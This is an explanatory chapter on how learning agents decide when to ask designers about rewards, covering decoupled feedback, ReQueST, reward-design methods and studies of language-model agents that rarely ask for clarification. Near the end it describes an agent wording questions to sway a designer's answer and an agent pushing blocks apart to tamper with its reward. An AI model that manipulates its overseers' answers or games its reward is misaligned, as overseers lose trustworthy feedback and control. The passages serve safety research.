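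When actions also change the state, the agent observes the transitions without having to ask about them. It can therefore be best to learn the dynamics first and ask afterwards. Suppose three corridors, each with a different unfamiliar floor, might lead to the door, but only one does. If the robot asks about every floor at the start, its total query cost is 6. If it first delivers a parcel by the long route and looks back from the door to see which corridor connects, it needs only one question, at a query cost of 2. Learning the dynamics has no query cost, but it can still cause damage. If the robot drove down all three corridors to find out which one connects, it would still incur any damage without seeing it.

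An agent that knows the dynamics can also tell which questions are pointless. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which every game passes through exactly once. Its reward can't affect the choice of moves, so the agent should never ask about it. Likewise, if every route to the door crosses the lobby carpet, the robot gains nothing by asking about the carpet, unless it can also choose not to deliver.

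*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small environments, each with a single choice. In one, the choice comes at the end of a fixed path, and the agent should query only there. In the other, the choice comes at the start and leads to two separate paths, and the agent should query at every step because each reward affects which path is better.

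### Why optimism never leads to a question

As in the corridor with the button, neither optimism nor posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) can determine when to ask, because both plan as if a single version of the environment were the real one. In any fully known environment, a query reduces the reward by $c$ and reveals nothing new. Schulze and Evans add that ordinary trial-and-error learning also fails to determine when to ask. Taking any action with a query yields exactly $c$ less reward than taking it without one, so the agent learns to stop asking.

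A question has value only to an agent that takes its own uncertainty into account when it plans. The standard way to do this is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. The delivery robot's starting state then includes both its location at the entrance and its 50% belief in varnish. A truthful answer moves that belief to 0% or 100% with equal probability. Over $n$ deliveries, asking first gives an expected total of $-2-7n$, compared with $-10n$ for never asking, so the robot asks.

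Larger problems have too many possible beliefs to plan for exactly. Schulze and Evans adapted a planner that simulates many possible futures, but it queried far too seldom. It estimated how simulated futures would turn out using a simple learner that improved only with answers from the real environment. Because the learner didn't use the answers to simulated queries, those queries couldn't help, and the planner made real queries only when simulated ones seemed to help. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the learner use the simulated answers too. The new planner was close to optimal on small problems, and on larger ones it beat a learner with hand-made rules for when to query.

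### Judging a state from somewhere else

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can ask only about the state it is in and the action it is taking. This restriction makes sense if the designer has to see the real situation to judge it. But the delivery robot would have to drive onto the varnish before it could ask about doing so.

Asking about a state from elsewhere also helps when something about that state corrupts the signal, as the shower does to the house robot's sensor. An agent that can judge the state only from inside it has no other report to check the signal against. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues study decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state $s$ receives a report on the reward of some state $s'$, which may be different from $s$.

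Their example has two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the reports that the agent receives there. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either report could be wrong, but not both, so the intended rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). An agent with decoupled feedback receives a report on both states from each state. If both reports are (0, 1), the intended rewards must be (0, 1), because otherwise both states would be corrupt, which the assumption forbids.

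The general theorem covers an agent that can get from any state to any other, where at most $q$ states corrupt the reports received in them. The agent can learn the entire intended reward function in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can receive reports on it in a state known to be safe, or
- the agent can receive reports on it in more than $2q$ different states.

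In the second case the agent takes a majority vote. Suppose that in the earlier building with five rooms, two of them corrupt, the agent could get a report on each room from all five rooms. At least three of the five reports on each room would then be correct, enough for a majority. With reports from only four rooms, the vote could be tied two to two. Once the conditions hold, a Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero.

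Everitt and colleagues mention several sources of such reports: a supervisor whose actions show which reachable states are better, stories about situations the agent has never been in, and occasional careful evaluations by a person. A mentor who names an action before the robot enters an unfamiliar area also judges the area from outside.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it hears the report. This suits faulty sensors, but a designer with a mistaken view of the floor will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks. Everitt and colleagues say such errors probably need different assumptions. If all the reports may be wrong in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

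### Asking about imagined behavior

To ask about a place without going there, the robot has to describe it to the designer. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST, in which the agent generates imaginary behavior and a person labels it. It works as follows:

1. The agent collects transitions without any rewards and uses them to train a model of the dynamics and of typical starting states.
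2. The agent uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories that should be informative to label.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the labels, and their average prediction serves as its reward model. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the model has learned.
5. In the real environment, the agent plans with the learned dynamics and the learned reward.

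In the second step, the agent looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label would be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the dynamics model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. Ideally $J$ would be the value of information, but that is too hard to compute, so the agent uses four substitutes and builds a trajectory for each. One looks for behavior on which the networks disagree. Another looks for the highest predicted reward, to catch cases where the model overrates something bad. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to add examples of unsafe behavior, and the fourth looks for behavior unlike anything the person has labeled so far.

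The last of these is a novelty objective, like those that made the robot cross every new floor. Here it does no harm because the agent only imagines the trajectory, and the agent learns about the designer's intent because the designer then labels it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the corner away from the trap, so it rarely came near it. In the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods used labels on real trajectories from the training setup. They recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognized all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

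The labels also corrected an error in the reward model, which early in training predicted that continuing past the goal toward the far corner would be good. The agent therefore generated hypothetical trajectories that did this, and the simulated person labeled those positions neutral.

The researchers designed this task to favor imagined trajectories. When they tested the agents under the training conditions instead, ReQueST did about as well as the comparison methods or worse. They also used programs in place of people, and these programs labeled every step correctly.

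More importantly, ReQueST doesn't remove all the danger of exploration. The agent gathers its dynamics data by following random policies, which may take it into unsafe states. This problem didn't arise on the map with the trap, because the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand. Reddy and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, and that the data could instead come from careful experts or past accidents.

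The model also has to be able to generate examples of the thing that matters. In a test with handwritten digits, the training setup contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4. ReQueST could generate questions about the missing digits because the researchers had trained its image generator on all ten. A generator trained only in the delivery robot's test building would probably never produce a picture of varnish, so the robot would have to take a photograph from the edge of the floor and build its question around that.

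### Careful people in place of random exploration

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people do the exploring instead of relying on random exploration. Their agent had to find and eat three apples in a simulated arena, which it saw in first person. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

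Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid falling, and the researchers trained the dynamics model on these recordings. Labeling took only 10 more hours, in which a contractor watched short imaginary clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. Most of the human effort therefore went into teaching the model how the world works. Curves beyond the first 250 or so hardly improved the agent.

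During training, this approach caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, all of them contractors' mistakes. The standard agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to stay away from the edge. It learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts.

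The dynamics model didn't need examples of falls. The final agent was about as safe when the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and collected new curves. The agent needed more detailed feedback than labels of good, neutral and unsafe. With only those labels, it could barely eat one apple, partly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

These contractors knew what to avoid because the researchers had told them, and the instructions for drawing the curves specified what counted as good or bad. If the instructions had omitted a hazard, the contractors might have walked into it and then rated it harmless. Similarly, the people who explore the building and label the clips for the delivery robot need to know about the varnish, or at least be able to recognize it.

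Some hazards also come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The cup has almost no intermediate state between safe and broken. In such cases, careful people will provide few examples of nearly unsafe situations, so the agent may have to learn from something cheaper, such as plastic cups.

### Choosing better questions

Besides labeling single trajectories, the designer can answer by choosing between candidate reward functions, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Suppose Alice wants an agent to book flights for her. She adjusts its reward function until it picks her favorite flight, a $7 nonstop. The agent never chose an overnight flight in her tests, so she forgets to penalize those, and it later books one. Under ordinary inverse reward design, the agent would learn only that the $7 flight was her favorite. The active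 method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favorite, but choosing the second reward function shows that she minds flying overnight.

Comparisons like this can reveal much more than a single choice. If a perfectly consistent designer picks the best of ten reward functions, the ten possible outcomes give at most 3.3 bits of information. Enough pairwise comparisons can reveal the full ranking, which has about 3.6 million possible outcomes, or 21.8 bits. In simulations without real designers, as few as five small questions led to better behavior in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

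Like ordinary inverse reward design, this method can't help with a feature absent from the training environment, such as varnish in the delivery robot's test building.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, change the environment instead. The designer writes a reward function, and the robot proposes a new environment in which the designer's next attempt should be most informative. The designer then revises the reward function to work there too. He and Dragan tested this with a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. They had fourteen robotics experts from their own institution each write reward functions over four rounds. The resulting cars broke fewer driving rules when the environments were chosen to be informative than when they were chosen at random or for having the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly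 empty road on which the current reward function led to a crash.

The program chose from a predefined set of road layouts. A delivery robot using this method could show its designer a simulated building with fresh varnish only if the set included fresh varnish. But once the robot has encountered an unfamiliar surface, it could add that surface to the set and ask the designer to revise the reward function to account for it.

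*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations. A person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. An earlier method detects which features the person demonstrated carefully, which they neglected and which don't matter. The new method keeps what the robot learned about the carefully demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have little weight. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories and asks which is better. It chooses the pairs that would reduce its uncertainty the most, and these now tend to differ in the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

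In simulation, the robot's reward function was on average 13.0% better after five questions than with the standard method, and in the best case 30.8% better after four. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting beliefs and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot has to find them itself. In simulation, when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good information and needed more questions to recover it.

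The explanations could also do harm after the first few questions. If people judge only the feature that the robot names, their answers don't show how to weigh it against everything else. The delivery robot needs that comparison too, because if the designer says only that crossing does some damage, the robot still doesn't know whether to cross. Damage of 3 would make the short route worth −7, which is better than going around, but damage of 20 would make the short route much worse than going around. The robot should ask the designer to choose between the two complete routes.

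### Whether language-model agents ask

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, which makes asking easier for them than for most robots, but they often don't ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing information, and each had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the agent's actions for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then an agent may already have done something that the answer would have ruled out.

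*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this weakness to training, which mainly teaches language models to answer questions and much less to recognize when to ask one. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that models also have trouble telling which instructions are incomplete. When the models interacted with the user about incomplete instructions, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone.

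*LHAW* measured the benefit of asking more closely. The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that need several software tools, then ran each model with and without a simulated user who knew the missing details. The figures show how often a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | One detail missing | Same, with a user to ask | Two details missing | Same, with a user to ask |
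|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

With complete instructions, the first three models solved all the original tasks, because the researchers had selected tasks those models could solve. Asking therefore recovered much, but not all, of the loss. GPT-5.2 tended to ask too much and the Gemini models too little. Vague wording could be worse than missing information, because an agent told to use "the file" often guessed confidently, while one told nothing about a file was more likely to notice the omission and ask.

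The problem remains in the newer models that have replaced these. Huang and colleagues tested agents running on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that they completed tasks while breaking unstated constraints. The researchers also recorded when the agents asked for clarification. Nobody replied to the questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of a full reply by substituting the same system's results on the same task with complete instructions. By this estimate, replies would have let the agents finish much of their unfinished work but would have prevented few of the broken constraints.

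A likely explanation is that agents ask when they are stuck. An agent that lacks a goal or a data source can't continue, so the gap is hard to miss. If it hasn't been told about a constraint, it can finish the task with no sign that anything is wrong. The delivery robot gets no such sign when it reaches the varnish, because nothing prevents it from driving across.

The harness, the software that manages a model's context and tools, also had more effect than the model on how often agents asked. So a developer may be able to get better questions without retraining the model, for instance by requiring a check before actions that depend on an unstated permission.

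Telling a model to ask for clarification may not be enough. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. The paper's remedy is to use separate rewards to teach the model when to ask and what to ask. The first reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This training requires examples for which somebody already knows the correct answer and whether the request was ambiguous.

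An agent that learns what the designer wants can still fail to deliver it. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user gradually reveals the requirements of a programming task and criticizes the work along the way. The best models discovered most of what the user wanted, but forgot requirements or introduced new bugs as the feedback accumulated.

### When answers mislead

Asking again helps with careless mistakes if they are independent. If three people are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. At even odds, this raises the value of the answer from 2.5 to 2.93 per delivery. Asking the two extra questions loses 4, which the higher value makes up after ten deliveries. But if all three wrongly believe that the robot has soft wheels, they will probably all make the same mistake, and a photograph of the wheels would help more than a fourth opinion.

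If two equally reliable people disagree, their answers cancel out and the robot is back at 50%. Before it treats the disagreement as noise, it should check whether they answered the same question. One may have meant the floor as it is today, and the other the floor once it has dried. The robot should store the date and the exact wording with each answer.

Imaginary situations can confuse people. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that trajectories optimized only for usefulness were often incomprehensible, and that the method worked best when every imagined step had to follow from the dynamics model. On the map with the trap, that restriction would have kept the agent from asking about the trap. A designer who can't understand a scene should be able to skip it, because a forced answer may be no better than a guess.

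Asking too many questions can be as bad as asking too few. *LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the user's loss of trust. Suppose the robot finds ten unfamiliar surfaces, each with a 10% chance of being varnished, and will pass each one only once. Asking about all ten incurs a total penalty of 20 and avoids an expected loss of 14. One general question, such as whether wheels are allowed on any freshly coated floor, might settle all ten for a penalty of 2. An agent can ask a general question like this whenever the answer about one state is informative about others.

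The most serious problem is that the agent may influence the answer. Suppose the robot asks, "The short route is much faster, so may I use it?" and this wording makes the designer more likely to agree. The designer now says yes 95% of the time if the surface is ordinary flooring and 60% of the time if it is varnish. The probability of varnish is still 39% after a yes, so the robot should go around whichever answer it gets, and asking has no value. A robot that took the short route after every yes would average −11.35 per delivery, which is worse than never asking. In the extreme case, where the robot can get a yes regardless of the floor, the answer contains no more information about intent than another crossing does.

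Rahtz and colleagues tested a physical form of this problem. In a second version of their arena, the distance between two blocks determined a standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from people's judgements of imagined clips, in which touching the blocks counted as unsafe, and it was the only agent that could do the task. This approach works only if people can recognize tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognize.

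For the delivery robot, simpler precautions may be enough. Someone other than the robot can write the question, the designer can see the original photograph, and the robot's reward shouldn't depend on whether the answer is yes.
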